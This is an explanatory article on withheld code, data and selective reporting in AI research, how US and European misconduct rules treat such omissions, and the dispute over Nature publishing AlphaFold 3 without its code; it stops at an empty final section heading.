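# Withheld methods and data in AI research, and the norms of scientific integrity

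## What does a reader need in order to check an AI result?

A result in artificial intelligence (AI) is usually a measurement of how often a program gets the right answer on a task, compared with an earlier program. To check it, a reader needs the data, the program, the test questions, and the number of tries the result took, but authors often withhold some of these.

Withholding methods and data goes against an old norm of science. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1942 that scientists give up ownership of their discoveries in return for recognition, and that they submit every claim to the scrutiny of their peers. Stodden (2010), in *The Scientific Method in Practice*, contrasts this with Fröhlich's 1998 account, in which scientists publish only enough to secure their claim to have been first and as little as possible that a competitor could use. She found some of both attitudes among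 the machine-learning researchers she surveyed, who mostly gave communal reasons for sharing their work and private reasons for not sharing it.

*Reproducibility vs. Replicability* (Plesser, 2018) recounts the geophysicist Jon Claerbout's 1992 argument that judging whether a computed result holds up no longer takes an expert, because "a clerk can do it". But the clerk needs the files behind the result, and a paper alone may not be enough. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, concluded that when a result comes from complex computation on large amounts of data, the methods section of an ordinary paper cannot hold enough information for anyone to repeat the work.

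### The parts of a result

A hypothetical paper presents a program that decides from a chest X-ray whether a patient has pneumonia. The program was right about 810 of 900 test X-rays, so the paper reports 90% accuracy, against 88% for the best existing program. The 90% figure depends on eight things.

| Part | In the X-ray paper | What a checker cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The X-rays and diagnoses from which the program learned | Train the program again, or look for test patients among the training patients |
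| Preparation of the data | The rules for discarding and relabeling images and for dividing them into training and test sets | Rebuild the set of images that the program actually learned from |
| Code | The software that trained the program and scored its answers | See whether the authors ran the method they describe |
| Settings | The authors' choices: length of training, random starting values, software versions (for a chatbot, also the prompt) | Run the code the way the authors ran it |
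| Weights | The numbers the program learned in training | Run the authors' own program, on these X-rays or any others |
| Test cases | The 900 X-rays and their correct diagnoses | Recompute the 90%, or judge how hard the cases were |
| Baselines | The existing program that scored 88% | Tell whether the authors gave the older program a fair run |
| Number of attempts | How many versions the authors trained and scored | Tell a typical score from a lucky one |

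Data preparation can decide the result. The National Academies note that two researchers who send the same query to the same database can end up with different datasets because they clean the data differently. Machine learning adds the risk of leakage, in which information from the test cases gets into the training. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways this can happen, including duplicate records and samples from one person appearing in both the training and test sets. If a patient in the invented paper had one X-ray in each set, the program might get the test X-ray right by recognizing the patient. A checker can discover this only with the images and the exact split between the sets.

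Readers need the code because a paper's description can differ from what the program does. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real mismatches from 72 papers. In one, the paper described scaling and shifting a signal by two learned quantities, but the code first squeezed both quantities into the range from 0 to 1. The hardest mismatches to spot were important steps in the code that the paper left out, since there is nothing in the text to compare them with. Even when given both the paper and the code, the best of the 22 language models tested, from a generation since superseded, found fewer than half of the real mismatches.

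Results seem easier to confirm when a paper shares its code as well as its data. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that confirmed the results of six of seven papers that came with both code and data, but only five of fifteen that came with data alone. Those samples are tiny. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) describes a larger effort, in which the researcher Edward Raff tried to rebuild the methods of 255 papers without consulting the original code. He succeeded with about 63% of them, and with 85% where the original authors helped. Part of that gap may come from knowledge the papers left out, though authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers.

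Readers need even the settings that look minor, because these can change a result. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) recounts a re-examination of results in reinforcement learning (training by reward), in which the random starting value and the scale of the rewards significantly changed the apparent improvement. As Coakley and colleagues point out, differences in hardware and software can also overturn a conclusion when the margin is narrow, such as two percentage points.

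Companies often release a model's weights and the code for running it but withhold the training code and data. A checker can then confirm a reported score of, say, 90%. But Hicsonmez and colleagues observe that it is hardly possible to find out from the weights alone what data the model learned from or how it was trained. The checker therefore still has to trust the company's explanation of the score.

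### Reproducing and replicating

A checker who has all eight parts can try to reproduce the result, which means getting the same result from the same data and code. Someone who has only the paper can still try to replicate it, which means testing the same claim with new data or a new implementation. To reproduce the X-ray result, a checker runs the original files on the original 900 images and sees whether the program gets about 810 right. To replicate it, a checker rewrites the program from the paper's description, or collects X-rays at another hospital, and sees whether the program does about as well.

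The two checks catch different errors. If the original code contains a mistake, anyone who reruns it will get the same wrong number, as the National Academies warn, although having the code may let them find the mistake. A replication avoids inheriting the original errors, but a failed one is hard to interpret. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, notes that different implementations of the same learning algorithm often perform quite differently. A failed replication may therefore mean that the claim is false or that the checker lacked an unreported setting, and nobody can easily tell which without the original files.

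Fields have used "reproducibility" and "replicability" in opposite senses. In laboratory science, "reproducibility" traditionally meant agreement between different laboratories using different equipment, while Claerbout used "reproducing" for rerunning the same software on the same data. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed, first used the laboratory meaning. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped ACM's two definitions to match other research communities. Badges already awarded did not change, so "Results Replicated" on a 2019 paper means what "Results Reproduced" means today. Coakley and colleagues don't distinguish between the two words. With any older source, it is safer to check what the second team reused than to rely on the word.

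### Three ways of withholding

Suppose now that the X-ray paper exists in three versions, each reporting 90%.

Version one states that the images belong to a hospital that is not allowed to publish patient records, so the paper comes with the code but not the images. Because this omission is declared, readers know they cannot recompute the 90%, and they can give it less weight, ask the hospital for access, or wait for a test elsewhere.

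In version two, the researchers began with 1,000 test X-rays, threw out 100 blurred ones and never mentioned it. The program would have got only 40 of the blurred ones right, so its score on the full set would have been 850 out of 1,000, or 85%. This is an undeclared omission, meaning one that leaves the reader unable to tell that anything is missing. Hicsonmez and colleagues write that they have seen authors exclude difficult samples in this way. An undeclared omission need not be deliberate, though the reader is in the same position either way. Baumgärtner and Gurevych list innocent causes of mismatches between paper and code: one person wrote the code and another the text, somebody simplified a description for readability, or the code changed after the manuscript was finished.

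In version three, the researchers kept every image but trained the program 20 times from different random starting values. The scores averaged 87%, and they published only the best run, which reached 90%. This is selective reporting, which means publishing only some of the runs, tests or comparisons made. Semmelrock and colleagues name publishing only the best run as a common obstacle to checking. Every published number is true, and anyone who receives the weights from that run will get 90% again. Yet chance is enough to explain the 90% score. If single runs scatter around 87% in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the best of 20 will land near 90% on average. The older program scores 88%, which is higher than the new one usually scores. Readers could have worked this out if the paper had reported "best of 20 runs, average 87%".

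Medicine has a form of words that separates version one from the other two. Under the EQUATOR Network's *Declaration of transparency* (2014), which the medical journal BMJ adopted, the lead author affirms that the account is honest and accurate, that it omits no important aspect of the study, and that it explains any departure from the original plan. The authors who kept the hospital's images and said so could sign that. The authors who silently dropped 100 X-rays, or 19 runs, could not. (Whether they also committed research misconduct, which US federal policy limits to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, is a separate question.)

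AI conferences use checklists to similar effect. *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem*, a 2026 paper, includes a completed checklist that asks whether the paper reports how many values its authors tried for each setting, how they chose the final one, and what hardware and software they used. The answer to the last question is "partial". Under the reviewing guidelines at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and authors should be rewarded for being open about limitations. Authors who answer "no" honestly therefore disclose what they left out at little risk to themselves.

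### Who sees what, and when

Most AI research appears at conferences, which select papers much as journals do. An editor, called an "area chair" at conferences, sends a submitted manuscript to a few researchers in the same field, the peer reviewers, who write reports on it. The authors may reply, and the editor accepts or rejects the paper.

Editors see the submission, the reviewers' reports and the correspondence. Reviewers see the manuscript and any supplementary files, which may include code, but they work under heavy time pressure, and NeurIPS does not require them to read the supplementary material. Acceptance therefore seldom means that anyone has rerun the experiment. Outside AI, one exception is the *American Journal of Political Science*, which pays a university to rerun the analysis in every article before publication. This takes about eight hours per article. According to the National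 Academies, only 8 of the first 116 articles passed the check on the first attempt.

Reviewers must also keep what they see confidential. NeurIPS forbids them to share or discuss anything related to a submission, and the conference AISTATS explicitly applies its confidentiality rule to submitted code. So authors can satisfy a reviewer with a file or an explanation that readers never get. Readers have the published paper and whatever the authors release with it, by choice or because a journal requires it. For a long time they usually did not see the reviewers' reports either, but *Nature* now publishes these for all research papers submitted since June 2025. A report that a company posts on its own website may have had no outside editor or reviewer.

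Some readers check a result months or years after publication, perhaps because they want to build on it or because they doubt it. If the files are not public, these readers have to ask the authors for them. In a computational physics study cited by the National Academies, investigators emailed 298 authors to ask for their code and data. Of those, 37% did not reply, 48% replied without sending anything, and 15% sent some of what was requested.

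### Why authors withhold

Researchers most often cite lack of time as their reason for not sharing code and data. When Stodden surveyed 134 people registered for NeurIPS, then called NIPS, 78% said the time needed to clean up and document code kept them from sharing it, 52% cited the prospect of answering users' questions, and 32% cited the advantage to competitors. Fifteen years later, the *Survey about Barriers and Solutions for Enhancing Computational Reproducibility in Scientific Research* (2025) found that lack of time was again the most common reason among 133 researchers from all fields, for both code (65%) and data (60%). Hicsonmez and colleagues reject this excuse, arguing that if the software is a mess, the results may well be too.

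These surveys provide little evidence about companies. Stodden excluded everyone without an American university email address, and most of the 2025 responses came from universities and research institutes. Companies have more to lose from helping a rival. Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that when a company does publish, either the paper contains enough for a competitor to rebuild the method, and secrecy delays the competitor only briefly, or it does not, and the paper has little scientific value. This argument is strong when the paper's contribution is a method, but weaker when the contribution is a capability that outsiders can test on a running system.

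Other reasons for withholding data or code concern third parties. Privacy law may forbid the release of medical records, and a license may forbid sharing a purchased dataset. Security can also be a reason, for example when a program that finds software flaws would help attackers as well as defenders.

Authors may also withhold code or data because they fear what a checker would find. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction*, a 2024 paper, lists the fear that shared code would expose faults, and the blog post *Why aren't people sharing their data and code?* describes researchers who refuse to share after somebody criticizes their work, in case the critic finds mistakes. Nobody knows how common this is. Stodden's questionnaire listed some thirty possible influences on the decision to share, but not fear of exposed errors.

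## When does leaving something out count as research misconduct?

Authors who drop 100 blurred X-rays without saying so mislead their readers, but whether they also commit research misconduct depends on whose definition applies. The American definition is the narrowest. *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), a regulation of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), limits misconduct to fabrication (making up data or results), plagiarism (taking other people's ideas or words without credit) and falsification, which includes "omitting data or results such that the research is not accurately represented".

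An omission therefore counts as falsification only if it misrepresents the research. If authors withhold their images and say so, the paper is harder to check but still accurate. The wording also refers to omitted data and results, not to code or descriptions of a method. Leaving out code or method descriptions is falsification only if it misrepresents the data or results.

The rule's test is whether the research record is accurate, and HHS's examples of that record range from raw data and laboratory notebooks to journal articles and online content. Authors who published only their best score might argue that the record is complete because the other scores are still in their notebooks. That defense looks weak, because the article is also part of the record, and it is the part that readers see.

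### What an investigator has to show

HHS sets three further conditions for a finding of misconduct. The act must depart significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community. The researcher must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The evidence must make the allegation more likely true than not. Honest error and differences of opinion are not misconduct.

Under this rule, accepted practices are the norms of the whole community that applies for and receives federal health research money. A machine-learning researcher who argues that everyone in a small subfield reports results a certain way therefore has a weaker defense than the phrase "relevant research community" suggests.

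Researchers act knowingly when they are aware of what they are doing, and recklessly when they report results with indifference to a known risk that the results are fabricated, falsified or plagiarized. Ordinary carelessness is not recklessness. Some definitions elsewhere set a lower threshold. According to the review *Research Misconduct*, the German Rectors' Conference includes incorrect information that a researcher gives through gross negligence.

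The researcher's own institution usually investigates, and it carries the burden of proof, although the accused has to prove any defense. HHS had planned to define "honest error" but dropped the idea after commenters objected, so investigators have to decide what the phrase covers. If the accused claims to have the records of the disputed work but refuses to hand them over, the refusal is evidence of misconduct. This provision applies only once somebody has made an allegation, so a reader who emails the authors for the same files and gets no answer cannot use it.

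HHS published the rule in September 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2025. Institutions must follow it for allegations they receive on or after January 1, 2026. Earlier allegations fall under the 2005 version, unless the institution and the accused both choose the new one in writing. The rule generally covers only misconduct alleged to have occurred in the six years before the allegation, but a researcher who keeps citing or reusing the disputed material for their own benefit can lose the protection of that time limit.

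The rule covers only biomedical and behavioral research with money from the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health. Much AI research has no such money. For the rest of federally funded science there is a government-wide policy from 2000, which the National Academies' *Fostering Integrity in Research* (2017) reproduces, and its definition of falsification has the same wording. (Whether either one binds a company that takes no federal money is a separate question.)

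### Where unshared data and code fit

*The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity* (2023), which ALLEA, the federation of European academies, wrote for research in all fields, defines falsification to include "omitting, or suppressing data or results without justification". This test depends on whether the researcher had a good reason for the omission, whereas the American one depends on whether the account is accurate. The two tests can give different results, since a researcher may have a decent reason for an omission that misleads people, or no reason for one that misleads nobody.

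ALLEA puts withholding data or results without justification in a separate list of "other unacceptable practices", along with selective citation and the misuse of statistics. Withheld code seems to belong there too, because ALLEA's code of conduct includes software among the results of research. Access to data should be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". The code of conduct is a framework for self-regulation, and national and institutional rules determine what happens to anyone who breaks it.

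The National Academies report *Fostering Integrity in Research* (2017) kept the American definition of misconduct but added a second category, "detrimental research practices". One of these is failing to make available the data, code or other material underlying a result when institutional or funder policy, or standard practice in the field, calls for it. Another is misleading statistical analysis that falls short of falsification. In 1992 an earlier Academies panel had listed practices whose seriousness scientists disagreed about, including refusing colleagues reasonable access to data. The 2017 committee considered some of the practices on that list plain violations. It wrote that detrimental practices, taken together, might harm research as much as misconduct does, or more.

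The National Academies committee's standard for sharing depends on existing policy and custom, which is a weakness. If no funder asks for code and hardly anyone in the field publishes it, withholding it is not a detrimental research practice under this standard. The committee also recommended that funders and journals ensure that, when a result is published or soon afterward, readers get enough information to reproduce it. That would close the gap, but only where funders and journals follow the recommendation.

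Before 2000, the US Public Health Service and the National Science Foundation also counted other serious deviations from accepted practice as misconduct. Universities opposed the clause as too vague, and the 2000 policy left it out. In 1995 a commission that Congress had set up under the Harvard professor Kenneth Ryan proposed a definition that covered omissions. Researchers would commit misconduct if they left out a fact, with intent to deceive or in reckless disregard for the truth, so that the account as a whole conveyed a significant falsehood. Critics called this definition open-ended and worried that it could make a missing citation misconduct, and the government did not adopt it.

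Denmark's experience gives the critics some support. In 2003, Danish investigators used a broad definition of scientific dishonesty to find against Bjørn Lomborg, whose book disputed that the world's environmental problems were getting worse. The science ministry overturned the finding, citing thin evidence and an overly broad definition, and Denmark later narrowed the definition. However, the National Academies committee found no sign that the American clause on serious deviations had discouraged innovative research while it was in force.

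In a 2015 study of 189 American universities, which the committee cites, more than half defined misconduct more broadly than the federal government does, and over 45% included other serious deviations in their definitions. Most of the broader policies date from after 2001. The same omission can therefore be misconduct under a university's policy but not under federal law.

### Four versions of one paper

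Suppose that a federal health grant paid for the X-ray paper, and that the paper exists in four versions, all reporting 90% accuracy.

In the first case, the authors keep their code because they hope to sell it, and they state this in the paper. In the second, a radiologist cropped every test X-ray by hand to show only the lungs. The paper doesn't mention this, so readers assume that the program worked on uncropped X-rays, on which it scores 82%. In the third, the authors trained the program thirty times and presented the best score as typical, although the average was 87%. In the fourth, the authors showed the reviewers the 900 test X-rays in confidence, but published neither the images nor a reason for withholding them.

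None of the three documents mentions such cases, so the verdicts below are a reading of their wording.

| Version | US federal rule | European code | 2017 committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code withheld and declared | Not misconduct | Unacceptable unless justified | Detrimental if policy or custom calls for code |
| Hidden cropping | Falsification, if the authors were at least reckless | Probably falsification | Same as the federal rule |
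| Best of thirty | Probably falsification | Falsification or misuse of statistics | Falsification or misleading statistics |
| Test data for reviewers only | Not misconduct | Unacceptable unless justified | Detrimental if policy or custom calls for data |

Under the federal test, withholding code is not misconduct, whatever the motive, if the paper is accurate, including about what is missing. Under the European code of conduct, the answer depends on the motive, and ALLEA does not list acceptable reasons. The European code recognizes intellectual property, but it is unclear whether a plan to sell software would be sufficient justification.

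The hidden cropping is harder to classify. The authors could say that they left out a description of a step, not any data or results. The natural reply is that they changed the data by replacing the original X-rays with cropped ones, and the federal definition covers changing data as well as omitting it. The 90% also describes a program plus a radiologist, while readers take it to describe the program alone. The Ryan commission's test would have been easier to apply here because it covered any omitted fact. Critics have accused Google researchers of a roughly similar omission in a chip-design paper published in 2021.

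A finding of misconduct also depends on what the authors knew. If the person who wrote the paper didn't know that a colleague had asked for the cropping, the omission would be an honest error. Baumgärtner and Gurevych include this kind of division of labor among their innocent explanations for mismatches between paper and code. If the writer knew but thought the step too trivial to mention, the defense is a difference of opinion. An email asking a colleague to keep quiet about the radiologist would defeat both defenses. Without that sort of evidence, an institution may be sure that the paper is misleading and still be unable to make a finding of misconduct.

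In the best-of-thirty version, it is easy to show that the authors acted knowingly, because they could hardly have picked out the best score without looking at the others. The 29 missing scores are plainly results, and the description "typical" is false. The remaining defence is that publishing the best run is accepted practice. An investigator could respond by citing the National Academies committee's recommendation that researchers disclose all the statistical tests they carry out, including those with negative findings, but a recommendation is weak proof of what a community already accepts.

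This case would be much harder to judge if the paper dropped the word "typical" and stated only that the program reached 90%, which is true of one run. An investigator would then have to show that readers take a single unexplained number to be representative. Most readers probably do, but the case would be closer to the committee's category of misleading analysis that falls short of falsification, which carries no federal penalty.

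The authors who showed their test data only to reviewers have not misrepresented anything either. Patient privacy might well justify withholding the images under the European code. But ALLEA also expects researchers to be open about how others can get access to data and permission to use them, so the authors would still be at fault for not explaining this. If somebody later alleged that the 90% figure was false, the authors would have to show investigators the X-rays or have their refusal count against them.

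### Is refusing to share a breach in itself?

The political scientist Nicole Janz (2015), in *Data secrecy: bad science or scientific misconduct?*, argues that researchers who refuse to share their data commit misconduct, because they break professional standards. Professional bodies in political science, psychology and economics, she notes, already expect researchers to share data. She exempts data that must be protected for reasons such as privacy or confidentiality. She cites a study in which Krawczyk and Reuben wrote to 200 authors whose economics papers promised data on request, and only 44% sent it.

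Janz bases part of her case on the American condition that misconduct must depart from accepted practice. This doesn't work, because such a departure counts as misconduct only if the researcher also fabricated, falsified or plagiarized something. Her argument fits British rules better. The British agreement on research integrity that she quotes describes misconduct as a failure to meet "ethical, legal and professional obligations", which could include an obligation to share.

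An older argument from medicine is based on harm. *Underreporting research is scientific misconduct* (1990) holds that researchers who fail to publish an adequate account of a well-designed clinical trial commit misconduct, because they can lead doctors to make bad treatment decisions.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023), in *The authors of research papers have no obligation to share their data*, takes the opposite view. He writes that authors needn't share anything, and adds, "I have no obligation to believe anything they write." He would rather ignore a paper than pester its authors for files. He concedes that ignoring a paper isn't enough when the research directly affects policy, and the same seems true for a hospital deciding whether to buy the X-ray program.

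Gelman's approach suits the paper that states its code was withheld, because readers know to discount it. Janz would call the same paper a breach if the field expects code to be shared, since a plan to sell the code is closer to the self-interest she criticizes than to the privacy concerns she accepts. They would also disagree about the test data that only reviewers saw, unless the X-rays were confidential. In that case, Janz would excuse the authors, but Gelman could still doubt them.

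Neither position helps much with the other two versions. Readers who don't know about the cropping can't allow for it unless they distrust every paper published without data. A duty to share code wouldn't expose the cropping either, because the radiologist did it by hand and only someone who saw the images could notice it. The best-of-thirty authors could meet a duty to share by publishing their data, code and winning weights without mentioning the other 29 runs.

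Janz's proposal is also open to a practical objection. If breaking a promise to share were misconduct, up to 112 of the 200 economics authors could have faced an investigation. HHS already estimates that its present rule takes 230 institutions about 221,000 hours of work a year. Some authors also aren't free to share their data. A commenter under Gelman's post, who assesses new medical technology, explained that companies release data only under strict secrecy agreements, so without secret data there would be no study. The commenter discloses in their papers that the data are confidential.

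Leaving the matter to readers also has drawbacks. Gelman was responding to Michael Stutzer, who complained that leading finance journals seem to prefer papers based on data that a firm supplied in confidence. If he is right, authors can benefit from secrecy even when individual readers doubt them. Secrecy also makes fraud harder to find. The National Academies report describes how Uri Simonsohn exposed two psychology professors who had fabricated data. He used statistical tests to check whether their datasets could have come from real experiments, which he could not have done without the datasets. The report also cites a study of 40 notorious misconduct cases, in which whistleblowers uncovered about half and failed replications and peer review only a few. More sharing would help outsiders catch fraud, but colleagues inside the laboratory would probably remain the main source of discoveries.

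In *Nature*, Daniele Fanelli proposed redefining misconduct as distorted reporting, to make it impossible to "lie by omission" (summarized in EASE's *Redefining misconduct*, 2013). The hidden cropping and the best-of-thirty score would then both be misconduct, unless the distortion was an honest mistake. The same rule would apply whether the missing item is data, a result or a step in the method. Authors who openly withhold their code have not distorted anything. Fanelli would leave them to journal editors, whose main task would be to enforce reporting guidelines and reject papers whose authors cannot or will not comply.

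## What do journals require, and why did Nature publish AlphaFold 3 without its code?

When authors openly withhold their code, whether a journal publishes the paper depends on its rules and how firmly its editors apply them. *Nature* and *Science*, the most prominent general science journals, both expect authors to share data and code but let editors make exceptions.

### The rules and the exceptions

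*Nature* adopted a rule on code in 2014. According to EASE's *Code share* (2015), when a paper's conclusions depend on code, the authors must state whether it is available and what restrictions apply to it. The rule does not itself require them to share the code, but the editors said they would insist on release where they considered it appropriate and reserved the right to reject a paper if important code was missing.

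The journal's wording is stricter elsewhere. An essay in Undark (2024) quotes a policy requiring authors to make data and code "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications". In practice, the editors decide which qualifications are undue.

Under *Our Code Policy*, the standard policy for all Springer Nature journals, including *Nature*, authors who submit a paper agree to share their new code with any researcher for free, but the publisher only "strongly" encourages them to make it public when the paper appears. Reviewers may ask for the code, and the *Nature* journals require authors to submit it for review. The publisher's example of a fair exception is code that can't be shared without exposing research participants' private data. Under the publisher's *Research data policy*, reviewers may also ask for the underlying data.

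*Science* has a firmer rule. Authors must put all data and code in the paper or in a permanent public repository, according to the journal's notes to a dataset about its own papers (Science, 2025). Editors make exceptions, for example for security or personal privacy. They made one in 2025 for a paper on screening DNA orders, whose most sensitive files go only to vetted applicants. Even so, by the journal's own count, only 41% of its 2021–2024 papers that generated code shared it.

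Some journals define their exceptions more narrowly. Under PLOS Biology's *Code Availability* policy, authors must publish all code needed to replicate their findings unless a specific legal or ethical restriction prevents it, and editors and reviewers should have the code from submission. Under PLOS Computational Biology's *Code Availability* policy, acceptable reasons for withholding code include export law and the risk that the code could also be used for harm. Authors with such a reason must still name a contact from whom readers can request the code.

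None of these policies lists commercial advantage as a reason to withhold code. But the reasons listed by *Science* and Springer Nature are only examples, and PLOS Computational Biology does not override authors' contracts, so these policies might still allow authors to withhold code as a trade secret.

*Science* tightened its rules in 2026. According to *Driving data sharing at the Science family journals*, a summary from the publishers' trade association STM, the journal found that authors often left out the numbers behind their graphs, and it is strengthening the requirement to supply them. It is also automating a reporting checklist for life-science papers, which authors found slow and difficult to fill in by hand. The journal's review also found that many authors hadn't shared code, but the stricter requirement concerns data.

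### Celera's genome

*Science* made an exception to its data-sharing rules for a company long before the AI boom. In February 2001, two teams published draft sequences of the human genome. The publicly funded team published in *Nature* and deposited its sequence in GenBank, a public database. The company Celera Genomics published in *Science*, which usually required authors to deposit DNA sequences in GenBank or an affiliated database. The editors let Celera keep its sequence on its own website instead, where academic researchers could use it but could download only a limited amount at a time. Other companies got access on different terms.

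Many biologists objected, and the National Academies set up a committee with members from universities and industry. Its report, the National Research Council's *Sharing Publication-Related Data and Materials* (2003), treats publication as an exchange in which authors disclose their findings in return for credit. Authors must release enough for others to verify or replicate the work, in a form that others can build on. Company scientists have the same duty as university scientists.

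Celera's arrangement would not have met the committee's standards. The committee wanted authors to deposit data in the field's usual public repository by the time of publication, and to let other researchers use it free of charge and without restriction.

The National Research Council committee recommended that journals' sharing policies cover any software and algorithms integral to a finding. It acknowledged that developers had long disagreed about publishing source code, because a rival can quickly copy and modify it. The committee offered its recommendations as best practices for discussion, so no journal had to adopt them.

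### What AlphaFold 3 does

On May 8, 2024, *Nature* published a paper from Google DeepMind and its spin-off Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to discover drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler et al., 2024) describes a program that predicts how molecules fit together. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, had become a standard tool for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 3 also handles DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules, which include most drugs.

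A user of AlphaFold 3 enters the sequence of each protein or strand of DNA or RNA and the chemical structure of any small molecule. The program starts with atoms in random positions and moves them step by step into a plausible arrangement. Different random starting values lead to different predictions, so its developers usually generated 25 for each complex and measured the accuracy of the one the program rated highest.

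The most important test for drug discovery used 428 structures of small molecules bound to proteins, from a benchmark called PoseBusters. A prediction passed if the root-mean-square distance between the predicted and measured positions of the small molecule's atoms was less than 2 angstroms (0.2 nanometers). AlphaFold 3 did far better than Vina, a standard program for this task, even though only Vina was given the protein's measured structure. To keep the test structures out of the training data, the researchers trained a separate version of the model only on structures released by September 30, 2019.

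The AlphaFold 3 paper also lists weaknesses. On the PoseBusters benchmark, 4.4% of predictions had the wrong handedness, meaning that part of the molecule was a mirror image of the real one. The model sometimes predicted structure in parts of a protein that have none. It also predicts a single static shape, although real molecules move. For antibodies, accuracy kept improving with up to 1,000 random starting values, which multiplies the computation needed.

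### What readers could check in May 2024

The AlphaFold 3 paper disclosed its main omission, the working code. Its code statement, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, directed readers to a web server for non-commercial use and to pseudocode, a step-by-step description of the algorithm that a computer cannot run. The paper was also published without the model's weights.

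Much of the work other than the code was open. The training data came from public databases, and the supplement listed the training settings. The authors also published their predictions for the PoseBusters benchmark, so readers could recompute the score. But readers couldn't confirm that the model had produced those predictions, or see how it did on other protein–ligand complexes.

The server was too limited for that. It accepted ten jobs a day per account, so one reader would have needed almost two and a half years to run the 8,856 recent structures on which the AlphaFold 3 paper evaluated the model. DeepMind soon raised the limit to 20, and *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins* gives it as 30 by 2025. A commenter on the Retraction Watch story pointed out that a dozen students with an account each could run about 7,000 structures a month.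 But the server accepted small molecules only from a fixed list, so even with extra accounts, nobody outside the two companies could test the model on a new drug candidate.

### The reviewer and the open letter

Roland Dunbrack, a structural biologist at Fox Chase Cancer Center, reviewed the paper for *Nature*. He asked repeatedly for the code but didn't get it. He told GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, that he had warned the editors that publishing without code would be a mistake. The editors didn't let him see the revised manuscript before publication, although he contacted the journal several times.

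Within days Dunbrack and nine other scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, had written an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They argued that the missing code had weakened peer review and that the server was too restricted for anyone to verify the paper's broad claims. They predicted that turning the pseudocode into a program of similar quality would take months, and that restricted access to the original would make the copy hard to validate. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected that DeepMind had received the credit of a *Nature* paper for disclosing about as much as a company would in an announcement on its own website.

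More than 1,000 scientists had signed by the end of May. After the first 500 or so signatures, DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs announced that they would release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months.

### Biosecurity or business?

*Nature* and the company gave different explanations for the missing code. Magdalena Skipper, the journal's editor in chief, told Retraction Watch that when code is unavailable, the editors consider many factors, including biosecurity, and work with authors on alternatives such as pseudocode. She was describing the general policy, but readers could easily take her to mean that AlphaFold 3 was too dangerous to release.

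John Jumper, one of the AlphaFold 3 paper's senior authors, reportedly said that DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed a marginal added risk. According to Nature's *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, the company initially said that the server balanced research access against commercial interests. Isomorphic Labs was already using AlphaFold 3 in its own drug projects and with pharmaceutical partners.

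Commercial interest explains the restrictions better than security does. A ban on commercial use does little to stop someone planning to make a weapon, and limiting the choice of small molecules protects a drug-discovery business. That limit might also have reduced misuse, so a security motive can't be ruled out. The journal's editor in chief had mentioned security, which journals recognize as grounds for an exception, but the company had mostly relied on commercial interest, which none of the journals list.

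*Nature* defended the decision in an editorial on May 22. The editors wrote that private companies fund most of the world's research and that much of it never appears in peer-reviewed journals. They argued that journals should therefore work with company scientists to get this research submitted for review, which implies that publishing a paper without code is better than not publishing it.

### Was a paper without code better than no paper?

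The paper did give outsiders something useful. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, told GEN that his group had started to rebuild AlphaFold 3 from the published pseudocode. Several other teams built similar models, and a promotional blog post would hardly have given them enough detail. In this respect, the letter was too harsh in comparing the paper to a website announcement.

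However, the editors had more than two options. They could have shared the code with reviewers only, as the journal's policy appears to intend. Reviewers must keep submissions confidential, so DeepMind would have given up little, though a company might worry about reviewers who advise its competitors. The editors could also have accepted the paper on condition that DeepMind release the model by a fixed date. DeepMind agreed to a date within days of the protest, which suggests that the editors could have obtained one earlier. But a protest by 1,000 scientists may have had more influence than one journal, and DeepMind might have taken its paper elsewhere.

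*Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an Undark essay also carried under that title by the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, suggests that DeepMind could have posted the paper as a preprint, without peer review, until it was ready to release everything needed to reproduce the results. Biologists would have had the same pseudocode on the same day, and having to wait for *Nature*'s endorsement would have given DeepMind an incentive to share the rest.

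The editorial also did not address the effect on other authors. AlQuraishi objected to a double standard that requires academics, but not industrial laboratories, to publish their source code, and he worried that it would lower standards across the field. Anshul Kundaje of Stanford University accepted that companies have no obligation to disclose the details of their products, but he called the paper "an advertisement and at best a white paper". In 2003, the National Research Council committee had rejected separate standards for companies.

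The editorial's argument is reasonable as a case for publishing company research. It doesn't explain why a reviewer couldn't run the program.

### The release in November 2024

DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use on November 11, 2024, as it had promised. Academic scientists could ask for the weights, and a user who signed as Tom (2024) wrote on a mailing list that approval took two to three days. On November 27, *Nature* published an *Addendum* by Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) with a link to the code.

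The addendum describes the released code as inference code, which runs the finished model but is not enough to train AlphaFold 3 again. The restriction on the weights also excludes scientists at drug companies, who have the most reason to test claims about drug binding and have new molecules to test them on.

### What independent work has shown since

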